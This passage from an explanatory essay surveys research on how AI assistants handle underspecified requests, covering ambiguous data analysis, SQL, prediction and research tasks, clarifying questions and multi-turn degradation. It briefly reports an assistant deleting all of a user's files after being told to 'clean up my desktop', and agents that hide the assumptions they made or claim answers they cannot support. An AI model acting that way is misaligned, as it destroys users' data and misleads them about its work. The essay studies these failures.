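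If monthly sales often vary by 50 items for no particular reason, selling 11 more than expected means little, but a shortfall of 140 is hard to dismiss. How much error the owner can tolerate depends on what they plan to do. An owner who can restore the old price tomorrow might act on weaker evidence than one who is deciding whether to close the shop.

An assistant with the records can do all of this arithmetic, but it can't find the owner's purpose in them. Other missing requirements are easier to recover. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 64 software and research tasks in which an agent could discover every unstated requirement without asking the user, by reading the project or running experiments. In their main example, a user asks for a program that retries payments after a timeout. The logs show that the payments have usually gone through,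 so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the instructions left such requirements out.

### Twenty-nine teams and one question

Experienced analysts also disagree when they have the same data and plenty of time. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Two people had rated each player's skin tone from a photograph, where one was available.

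The researchers expressed every team's result as an odds ratio. The odds of a red card are the probability p that a player gets one divided by the probability that he doesn't, so

odds ratio = [p(dark) / (1 − p(dark))] ÷ [p(light) / (1 − p(light))].

A ratio of 1 means no difference. If players with the lightest skin got a red card in 4 of every 1,000 matches, a ratio of 1.31 would mean about 5.2 per 1,000 for players with the darkest skin.

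The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to give dark-skinned players more red cards, and nine found no significant relationship. The full range exaggerates the disagreement, because 26 of the 29 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.48. The team with the highest estimate gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 78.66, which rules out very little. But even without the extreme results, whether a football league learned of a clear difference or none might have depended on which team it hired.

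All the teams accounted for the number of games, but beyond that they adjusted for 21 different combinations of factors. The player's position was the only other factor that more than half of the teams included. Ten teams had adjusted for a player's club or league, although the data gave only his current one and the red cards came from his whole career. After a debate about this, the organisers asked those teams to repeat their analyses without these factors and let them choose which version to submit.

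Some of the disagreement may come from the question, which could mean either whether dark-skinned players get more red cards or whether referees treat the same foul differently depending on who commits it. Suppose defenders commit more serious fouls and dark-skinned players are more often defenders. An analyst asking the first question should leave position out, because only skin tone and the number of red cards matter. An analyst asking the second should adjust for position, and could therefore report a different number even if both analyses were flawless.

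None of the analysts' prior beliefs, expertise, or ratings of each other's work readily explained the differences. The analysts had also commented on each other's methods and had a chance to revise their own, which should have brought the results closer together. Someone who puts the same question to an assistant normally gets one estimate and cannot see what the other 28 would have been.

### Database questions with two correct answers

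Much simpler questions contain similar choices. Many companies let their staff ask for figures in ordinary language, which a model turns into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If the query runs but calculates something the user didn't mean, the user gets a believable number instead of the error message that a failed query would produce.

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) illustrates this with a request for the "average rental price per day" of some films, which could be calculated in two ways. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging their daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price, $6, by the average rental length, four days, gives $1.50.

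A choice of this kind contributed to an influential finding that high public debt slows economic growth. The study averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. It reported growth of −0.1% a year for high-debt countries. With corrected data and every year counted equally, the figure was 2.2%. Some of that difference came from the corrections rather than the change in averaging.

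Xu and colleagues tested four models on 204 sets of three requests. In each set, one request left a single choice open, and the other two each specified one of the possible readings. They instructed the models to state any important assumption and to provide queries for other readings the request supported.

The models answered the specific requests correctly in 80% to 98% of cases. On the open request, they often gave only one answer, even when they had answered both specific versions correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both answers in 58% of the sets where it could calculate both, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. When a model left out a reading, it could usually calculate it on request, so the omissions were mostly failures to report the choice, not a lack of skill. The models very rarely described a choice as open when the wording had settled it.

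Two authors removed any sets that a reasonable analyst would read only one way, so the test doesn't show how often such choices arise. BIRD, an existing collection of database questions, gives a better idea. About one in ten of its development questions has a different answer under another reading that the wording allows. One question, for example, is how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. BIRD's official answer is 2,260 because its query counts every matching transaction, but counting each account once gives 55.

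BIRD counts the second figure as wrong, although most people would probably consider it the better answer. On 79 questions with two valid readings, the four models were 25% accurate when graded against BIRD's official answers and 57% accurate when Xu and colleagues accepted either reading. As with software tests, a correct score shows only that the model made the same choice as the question's author.

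When a request can be read two ways, an assistant can give both answers so the user doesn't have to specify the choice in advance. Xu and colleagues had a model first decide whether a request left a choice open, then calculate the answer for each reading. In simulated conversations, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The approach works best when there are few choices, because four choices with two options each would give the user 16 answers.

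### Predicting the wrong thing

An assistant that builds a predictive model can make a larger mistake by predicting something the user didn't ask about. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write and run their own data analysis. One set of 51 tasks left unclear which quantity to predict. One of these tasks, about bicycle hire, originally asked the agent to predict "count", a column in the data. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a made-up but plausible column, "val_2", and asked the agent to predict "value".

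The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of ambiguous tasks in which the agent predicted the wrong column.

| Model | Score, complete request | Score, ambiguous request | Score, ambiguous request with one question allowed | Wrong column, no question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% |
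| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% |

Nothing in the request or the data identified the right column, so even a careful agent would have guessed wrong about half the time. The more serious failure was that the agents told the user about the choice in at most 4% of their final answers, even though they sometimes acknowledged it in their working notes. The programs ran and produced predictions in the correct format, so a user who checked only those things would have found nothing wrong.

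Another 61 tasks said what to predict but not how the predictions would be scored. The score determines which errors matter. Suppose the shop owner is choosing between two programs that forecast daily sales. Over ten days, the first is wrong by 10 items every day, while the second is right on nine days and wrong by 80 on the tenth. The second has the smaller average error, 8 items against 10. But another common method penalises large mistakes by squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root. By that method, the first program's error is 10 and the second's is 25.3. An owner with no storage space might prefer the first program, since a single error of 80 could leave the shelves empty.

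Without the scoring method, the agents' average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09. In 16% to 62% of runs, depending on the model, the agent either aimed at a different scoring method or made no real attempt, for example by predicting the same value for every case. These runs ended without any warning that the scoring method was missing.

The answer to a single question recovered much of the loss in both sets of tasks, but the agents were poor at deciding when to ask. When the instructions discouraged unnecessary questions, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring method, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of those tasks. When the instructions encouraged questions, the models also asked them in complete tasks, often about the user's style preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result under the stricter instructions, asking questions in 94% of the tasks with an unclear column and in none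 of the complete ones. No model was reliable in both sets.

The tasks were artificial, since few real databases have columns named "val_1" and "val_2". The questions were also answered truthfully by another language model that knew the right answer, but a manager who wants to "predict demand" may not have decided whether that means orders received or goods delivered.

### A well-sourced report on another question

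Deep research agents search the web over many steps, read what they find and write long reports with citations. Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out of their requests to these agents by asking three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction, to share two weeks of their conversations. The participants rewrote each query until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query included information that was missing from the first.

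Of the 176 first queries, 45% lacked a scope (such as a period, place or group of people), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as which comparisons it should make. About a fifth lacked more than one of these. The participants shared only conversations in which the first report had disappointed them, so the figures describe unsuccessful queries, not all queries. Three participants are also too few to show what most researchers omit.

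Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from complete queries in three benchmarks, ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench. They tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and two fairly small models trained for this kind of work, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report against the complete query. Testing three agents on three benchmarks gave nine comparisons for each kind of omission.

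| Missing information | Share of the 176 first queries | Comparisons with a significant fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 45% | 7 of 9 |
| Terminology | 37% | 7 of 9 |
| Preferences | 33% | 4 of 9 |
| All applicable kinds together | Not measured | 9 of 9 |

On ResearchQA, for example, Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 0.84 with complete queries, 0.68 without the scope, 0.62 without precise terms and 0.33 without any of the applicable details. Across the nine comparisons, removing all these details lowered average scores by 26% to 65%.

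Preferences seem to matter less, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other two. Only 27 of the ResearchQA queries contained any preferences to remove, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The rubrics may also give little weight to things like format, so the scores could understate how disappointed a researcher would be to get an essay when they need a table for a grant application.

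One query asked about the advantages and risks of nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug inhaled as a mist, for bleeding after a tonsil operation. DR Tulu's report scored 0.83 when the query mentioned the operation. When the query left it out, the report was mainly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and the score fell to 0.42. A doctor preparing for tonsil patients could check every citation in the second report and find it accurate, even though most of the report was about a different condition.

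Wen and colleagues measured this difference between support and relevance by calculating citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany. They tested two agents on two benchmarks, leaving out Tongyi DeepResearch because it doesn't provide citations. When all the applicable details were missing, precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. The citations were far from perfect even with the details included, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the reports had become less useful to the person asking.

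Vaguer wording didn't always lower the score. When Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a query about a skin disease, DR Tulu still discussed severe cases and kept its perfect score. When they replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" in a query about purifying biogas, the score rose because the agent covered the original chemical along with others. But when "a fungus" replaced *Duddingtonia flagrans*, the report covered other species instead, and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who doesn't know the fungus's name can't add it to the query, but might be able to describe where they found it.

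The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the omissions. Even when all the applicable details were missing, they carried on as if the query were complete in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of the runs with all these details missing, and the other two agents did so in no more than 2%. In the remaining runs, the agents stated an assumption and continued. Reports with stated assumptions often lost more points than reports by agents that noticed nothing, perhaps because agents tend to notice only the most serious gaps.

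When details were missing, the agents' searches also used fewer words from the user's query and more words that appeared in neither the query nor anything the agents had read. The agents opened more new documents but didn't use them more in later searches. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents filled in the missing details from their training. That would explain how a report can shift to a more familiar topic even though each citation is sound.

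### Where convention settles the choice

Some choices in data analysis have a conventional answer that users needn't state. Xu and colleagues examined how BIRD and a similar collection, Spider, resolve choices that their questions leave open. Every group of authors made the same choice in at least 91% of cases on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 and 10, and on how to treat missing values.

Database queries that answer the same kind of question can treat ties differently. When a question asks for the largest or smallest of something, the queries written for BIRD and Spider return a single result over 90% of the time. But Spider also contains questions from two older collections on geography and restaurants, and the queries for those do so in only 21 of 247 cases. Someone asking for "the best-selling product" would have to know which convention the assistant followed. The assistant could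 avoid the problem by listing every product tied for first place.

Users have to specify less when their question has a standard metric. Statistical agencies publish a definition of unemployment, so someone who asks for a country's unemployment rate doesn't have to say whether it should include students who aren't looking for work. Retailers use like-for-like sales, which usually compares the revenue of the same shops with the same period a year earlier. This defines sales, the period and the comparison. For the shop in the example, assuming that it also charged $10 last year, like-for-like sales rose by 35% in September, from $8,000 to $10,800. But the measure doesn't show what caused the growth, and the number of items sold was already up by 11% in August, before the price changed. An assistant that chose this measure because it is standard would give the owner a precise figure that doesn't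 answer their question.

Researchers can also settle choices in advance by preregistering a study, which means publishing the question and planned analysis before they see the results. This prevents them from picking whichever method gives the result they hoped for. They still have to choose which method to plan, and the 29 teams could have preregistered 29 different analyses of the red cards. Once a detailed plan exists, though, "run the planned analysis" is a short request that leaves an assistant little to guess, because the user has already specified the analysis in the plan.

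If nobody has made the choices beforehand, an analyst can run every defensible combination and report how much the results vary. *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the red card researchers recommend this method, called multiverse analysis, to people who can't recruit dozens of teams. An assistant can do the extra calculations quickly, but the share of combinations that give an answer isn't the probability that the answer is right. Three of the four combinations in the price example give the answer "no", which doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the price rise was harmless. The assistant would help the owner more by explaining that the new price seems to have hurt only if they care about the number of items sold and consider the nearby shop a good guide to this September.

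## What an assistant can guess, look up or ask for

The shop owner's question about the price rise may give one assistant enough context but not another. Suppose the owner used an assistant in August to write the notice about the new price. If that assistant can still read the conversation, it can allow for customers who bought early because of the notice. An assistant without access to that conversation would need the owner to mention the notice. The question and the sales records are the same in both cases, so specification need depends on the assistant as well as the request.

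Whether a model can ask a useful clarifying question also depends on what it knows. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, discuss the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both films could ask which one the user means, but a model that knows only the 2016 film has no alternative to offer.

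To estimate M, Tang and colleagues ask a model several times for every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a clearer version of the question, such as one that names the 1967 film, and then answers that version repeatedly. The answer counts only if the model reliably repeats it. On a collection of ambiguous factual questions, more capable models could give more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving all of them. Adding "the 1967 film" to a question is enough if the model has information about both films, but it helps little if the model has no information about the older film and can't look it up.

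### Guessing what people usually want

An assistant can fill some gaps by guessing what most people would want. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often such guesses succeed. They studied prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for an application to follow with every customer. Their three main tasks were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, they collected 20 requirements that a developer might have, such as mentioning visa rules in travel advice. Each prompt stated ten of these requirements, and automatic checkers tested the replies against all 20.

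The main comparison covered GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which all date from 2024 or early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, the models guessed an unstated requirement well enough to meet it at least 98% of the time. The other 58.9% include both requirements that the replies met nine times in ten and ones they almost never met, so that figure isn't an error rate. On average, accuracy was 22.6% lower when the prompt left a requirement out, and in the worst case it was 93.1% lower.

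The models guessed best about format. They almost always met 70.7% of the unstated format requirements, such as starting with a short summary, probably because developers train models to write this way for everyone. The share was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about weather that could disrupt their plans. That figure may be too high, because the checkers counted these requirements as met whenever they didn't apply.

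Developers seem to be poor judges of what they need to specify. Even when the test prompt left out requirements that came from existing prompts, the models almost always met 65.2% of them, so developers had often written down what the models would have done anyway.

The models guessed less well in two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, where they almost always met 25.1% of the unstated requirements. The health requirements were general, such as flagging symptoms that need urgent care. A model can learn from other conversations that a reply about ibuprofen should mention blood thinners, but not whether this user takes one.

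Newer models vary widely in how well they work out what they haven't been told. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests this with stories that contain a problem to solve, and in some tasks the model isn't given the question. To succeed, it has to get every fact right and take the required action. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.1 on the tasks without a question, the same as its overall score, so leaving out the question didn't lower its score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 22.0, although it was second best at recovering the facts of the story. Three models scored below 5. These results show how much the choice of model can matter, although finding a problem in a story is different from guessing a user's preferences.

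### How an update can change what the user has to say

A guess that works today may fail after the developer updates the model. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When the prompt left a requirement out, accuracy fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Someone who had relied on that default now had to ask for it.

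Such changes can be hard to notice. Suppose that a requirement applies to 20% of requests, that the model violates it in half of those, and that a developer who reads a faulty reply always spots the fault. The chance of finding a violation in any one reply is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer has to read

N = log(1 − 0.95) ÷ log(1 − 0.1) ≈ 28.4

replies, or 29 in practice. They would have to do so again after each update, and for rarer requirements they would need to read many more.

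### Why stating everything can backfire

Stating every requirement in a prompt can make the answers worse. In a study by Yang and colleagues, the models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

Some requirements also conflict. In about 11% of pairs, stating one lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5%. For example, a prompt that asked for code explanations a beginner could follow made the models less likely to describe how the code handled errors. The researchers wrote a program that tried different selections of requirements and kept the best. The prompts it chose were 41% to 45% shorter than the full ones and improved Llama's accuracy by 3.8% on average, mostly by leaving out what the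 model did by default.

An unnecessary detail can also mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming problem with the full description but solved it after the researchers removed some information. In 19 of them, a stated limit, such as the range of a number, prompted the model to use a memorised shortcut that didn't suit the problem. These cases illustrate how leaving out information can help, but they don't measure how often it does. In Richter and Papadakis's tests on the same collection of problems, a later Claude model did slightly worse on average with the vaguer descriptions.

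### Looking up files, records and past conversations

An assistant with access to the right material may not have to guess, but agents tend to overlook some kinds of missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares complete tasks with versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were missing or ambiguous. When the context was missing or ambiguous, agents used about 66,600 more tokens than with complete instructions, plausibly because they had to find and compare possible sources of data. When the constraints were missing or ambiguous, agents finished only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Agents have a reason to search for a file they can't continue without, but they can finish a task without knowing about a constraint they have broken.

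When goals were unclear, however, agents completed 57.2 percentage points fewer tasks, partly because some paused to ask for the information they needed. An agent can learn from a project's files how the code works, but seldom what the user wants changed.

Looking things up helps more with a failing test than with a first question about back pain. The project's files are what the assistant has to repair, so reading them shows their current state. A medical record, even if the assistant can open it, describes the person at earlier appointments. It probably won't include the tablets they bought at a supermarket yesterday or the medicine they stopped taking last week, and it can't include how their back feels this morning.

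Past conversations can supply personal facts that aren't in any file, such as which stories about the user's sister the family enjoys. They can also mislead an assistant, which might conclude that a user takes a blood thinner because the user once asked about their mother's.

Models also differ in how well they use information from earlier in a conversation. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this with personal agents. When the conversation was much longer, GPT-5 still correctly answered 94.0% of the questions it had initially got right. Openly available models lost more, by widely varying amounts. Some models claimed they could answer questions that they couldn't answer correctly from the evidence. So a user can't safely leave out a fact just because they mentioned it earlier.

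### Recognising a gap without asking about it

When an assistant can neither guess nor look up a fact, it can ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models ask, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the United States and Britain. The ten models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of similar age or older.

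When the researchers asked GPT-4o to classify questions as ambiguous or not, it correctly labelled 80.3% of the ambiguous ones. Given the ambiguous questions to answer, it responded with a request for clarification in 0.5% of cases. Across all ten models, that rate ranged from 0.2% to 4.9%.

The word "knowing" in the paper's title slightly overstates the result. GPT-4o also judged 61.9% of the unambiguous questions to be ambiguous, so much of its apparent success came from a tendency to say "ambiguous" whenever someone raised the possibility. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency and recognised only 15.0% of the ambiguous questions. The evidence that models rarely ask for clarification is much stronger than the evidence that they recognise when they need it.

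The models were even less likely to ask for clarification when they had relevant Wikipedia passages. Their average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so for only 2.4% of them, down from 4.9%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable. A passage might give the programme's start date in both countries, but not where the user lives.

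Some newer models ask more often when they work as agents. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks in a simulated company and a tool for asking the user questions. Each model had 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

GPT-5.2 asked questions more often than Claude, and its questions tended to be more specific, but it completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with Claude's 11%. This doesn't show that asking fewer questions is better, because the two models differ in many other ways and the tasks were so hard that the models usually failed even with full instructions.

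### How long a question can wait

When the two models did ask, their first question came on average 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. To measure how such delays affect success, Gulati and colleagues removed one kind of information from a task and then supplied it at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had asked. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that require online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of the software tasks described earlier.

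| Missing information | Complete from the start | Supplied after 10% of the task | After 50% | After 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Source of data, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Source of data, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

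In MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal helped a lot at the start of a task but hardly at all by the middle. An agent might, for example, spend 30 actions building the wrong table before it learns that a quarterly report should follow the company's financial year. Naming the data source stayed useful for longer, perhaps because agents could find some of the data themselves.

Gulati and colleagues express the cost of waiting as an upper limit. If V(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information, then

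V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If 15 of an agent's first 20 actions depended on which quarters the user meant, an answer after those 20 actions would be at most 25% as useful as one at the start.

The formula assumes that an agent can't undo its work, but changes to code can often be undone. That may be why late answers still helped in SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that received the missing information after 90% of the task did 12 to 25 percentage points better than agents that never received it. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no clarification. Each row of the table is based on only 18 to 31 model-task pairs, so small differences mean little.

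### What gets lost when details arrive late

Even when an assistant asks a good question, the answer comes in a later message, and models often use later messages badly. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, models scored lower when the information arrived piece by piece. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models did 95% as well as with the original wording, so most of the drop came from splitting the information across turns rather than from rewording it. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to lower scores.

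Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate a model's ability from its consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the best, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading the information over several turns lowered ability by 16% on average but more than doubled the gap, to about 50 points. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did in a particular conversation depended much more on luck.

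On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% when the details arrived one at a time. Repeating the details raised the average to 65.3% when every message restated the earlier ones, and to 76.6% when a final message listed them all. The average was 90.9% when the full list was in the first message of a new conversation. When a long conversation goes wrong, a user may therefore do better to start a new one with everything in the first message than to keep correcting the assistant.

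These experiments don't show that clarifying questions are harmful. An assistant that asks before attempting an answer has no premature solution to rely on, so its performance would probably drop less.

Models newer than those in the original study still have this problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% when given full instructions and 48.5% when given them in pieces. Giving a model documents to consult doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that all ten models tested became less reliable under these conditions, by 5.1 to 7.8 points, although their best answers held up well.

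Training can remove much of the loss. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed 75% to 100% of the performance gap between getting the details all at once and getting them one by one, though the smallest model got worse at handling complete requests. If an assistant has had such training, its user can start with a short request and add details later with less harm to the result.

### OpenAI's guidance on assuming and asking

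OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and its advice on asking questions has changed over time. The blogger thezvi quotes the early wording in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* as "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and a later version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Under the later wording, a model can state an assumption about missing context and continue without making the user wait. This is only a guideline, and OpenAI says in its summary that users and developers can override most guidelines.

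The October 2025 edition covers assistants that take actions as well as answer questions. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). The document tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. It doesn't specify when asking is appropriate, which a value-of-information calculation is meant to determine.

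Stating an assumption works well when the user can check it before anything depends on it. If an assistant writes "I have read 03/05/2026 as 3 May", an American user can correct it at once. But Wen and colleagues found with research reports that stating an assumption doesn't guarantee a good answer.

If an assistant is asked to clear a desktop, stating its assumption after it has deleted the files doesn't help. It could ask first, or move everything into one new folder and tell the user where it is. Moving the files would clear the desktop and still let a user who had meant something else get every file back.

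## What comparisons across domains have found

Separate tests of code, law and medicine remove different amounts of information, so their results don't show which domain needs the most context. A few studies have each applied one method to several kinds of work. They measure how much users leave to the model, how much a shorter prompt worsens its work, how often an agent fails when a particular detail is missing, and how often an assistant works out which task the user has in mind.

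### How much people leave to Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. For the June 2026 edition, an automatic classifier sorted conversations by what they produced, such as an explanation, a translation or an app, and rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The ratings were lowest for calculations, translations and answers to questions, and highest for apps and websites, games and presentations. Anthropic's explanation is that the original text largely determines a translation, while building a website means choosing among many possibilities.

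Outputs with higher ratings also tended to use more computing, measured in tokens, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 is perfect). Among work-related conversations, those about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median, and those that produced an explanation used about a fifth as many. An app requires more text and more decisions than an explanation, which could account for much of the correlation.

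The ratings measure how much people delegate, not how much context a good answer needs. Blog posts are the clearest example. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, but the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt. People were asking for much the same thing, so the posts presumably depended on similar information. Some Claude Code users may have kept notes and earlier posts in files that the agent could read, and others may have been happy with whatever it wrote.

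Across all conversations, ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two products. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. For scripts and short pieces of code, the difference was 0.53 points. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Sonnet.

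People leave a choice open for several reasons. Someone who asks for a simple game may not care what colour the spaceship is, while someone who gets a teasing wedding speech may not know that a tender one was possible. Claude decides a lot in both cases, but only the second user had something to add. The ibuprofen request would probably get a low rating, like other questions with short answers, yet the answer depends on which medicines the person takes.

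The amount of computing a request uses is just as unreliable a sign of how much context it needs from the user. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, but even a very short reply about a medicine can be wrong for the person who asked if the assistant doesn't know enough about them.

Anthropic also estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. On average, replies required about one more year than prompts. The gap was 2.6 years for images and graphics and 1.7 for apps and websites, but close to zero for blog posts and academic papers. Anthropic suggests that people who want text for an audience often paste in a draft or source material written in the same style. If so, a request for an article may include much of its context, while a request for an app may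 be only a brief description. The gap could also exist just because people type casually and Claude replies in polished prose.

An earlier edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), found that the share of conversations in which users handed over complete tasks with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. The report suggests that models may have become better at anticipating what users want, or that users may have become more confident about delegating. Only the first explanation would mean that users need to say less.

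Appel and colleagues also studied businesses that connect their own software to Claude. They concluded that a lack of context limits sophisticated uses in complex domains, and that some firms may have to modernise their data and collect scattered information before a model can help. This is plausible, but they observed how firms already use Claude and didn't measure how much a model's work improves when it is given more context.

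### Shorter instructions for professional work

OpenAI researchers ran an experiment in which they took context away from prompts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the original prompts give the full context. Other experts in the same occupation then compare unlabeled work from a model and a professional.

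The researchers shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length in tokens, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Graders judged GPT-5's work to be worse with the shorter prompts, and the researchers report that it struggled to work out the missing context.

GPT-5 could still have found some of the missing information in the attached files. The test therefore measures how well it searches and infers, as well as how much it needs to be told. The 42% figure is also a poor measure of how much information was lost, since a page of formatting advice may matter less than one date.

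GDPval could in principle show which occupations need the most context. Patwardhan and colleagues break down their main results by occupation, but not their results for the shortened prompts. Experts graded a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, so a single changed verdict could have moved an occupation's result by 20 percentage points.

Starting from a complete prompt causes another problem, because real requests are seldom complete. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 requests that people typed to coding assistants with 1,229 problem descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. About 88% of the real requests contained little more than the problem or the requested feature, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Even with several details removed, a benchmark prompt can therefore contain more than most programmers type.

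*RealSWE* concludes that benchmarks probably overestimate how well models handle real requests. It covers only coding, and the difference between test prompts and real ones could be larger or smaller in law or medicine. If the difference does vary by domain, removing the same share of each prompt would not allow a fair comparison between domains.

### What happens when one detail is missing

Pu and colleagues took a more controlled approach in LHAW, removing one or two details at a time from three collections of tasks for agents. They used SWE-Bench Pro for coding, MCP-Atlas for online tools, and TheAgentCompany for office work in a simulated firm. They sorted the details into four kinds:

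- Goals cover what the agent should produce and what counts as finished. A request to "write the summary" may not say what to summarise or for whom.
- Constraints are limits and methods, such as the budget for a "reasonable" flight.
- Inputs are the files, data and systems to use, such as which dataset is the latest.
- Context is background knowledge, such as which people "the team" refers to.

A language model first rated how critical each detail was and how easily an agent could guess it, with scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers combined the two:

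priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

Suppose an agent has to save a report under a particular name. The name is critical and impossible to guess, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file can be just as critical, but the agent may find it by listing a folder's contents, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Like specification need, the formula subtracts what the assistant could find out for itself.

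The researchers then checked these predictions by having agents try each altered task several times. A missing detail was outcome-critical if every attempt failed. It was divergent if at least one attempt succeeded but the attempts ended differently, and benign if they all reached the same successful result. The researchers discarded altered prompts that had become a different but valid task. For example, removing the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users.

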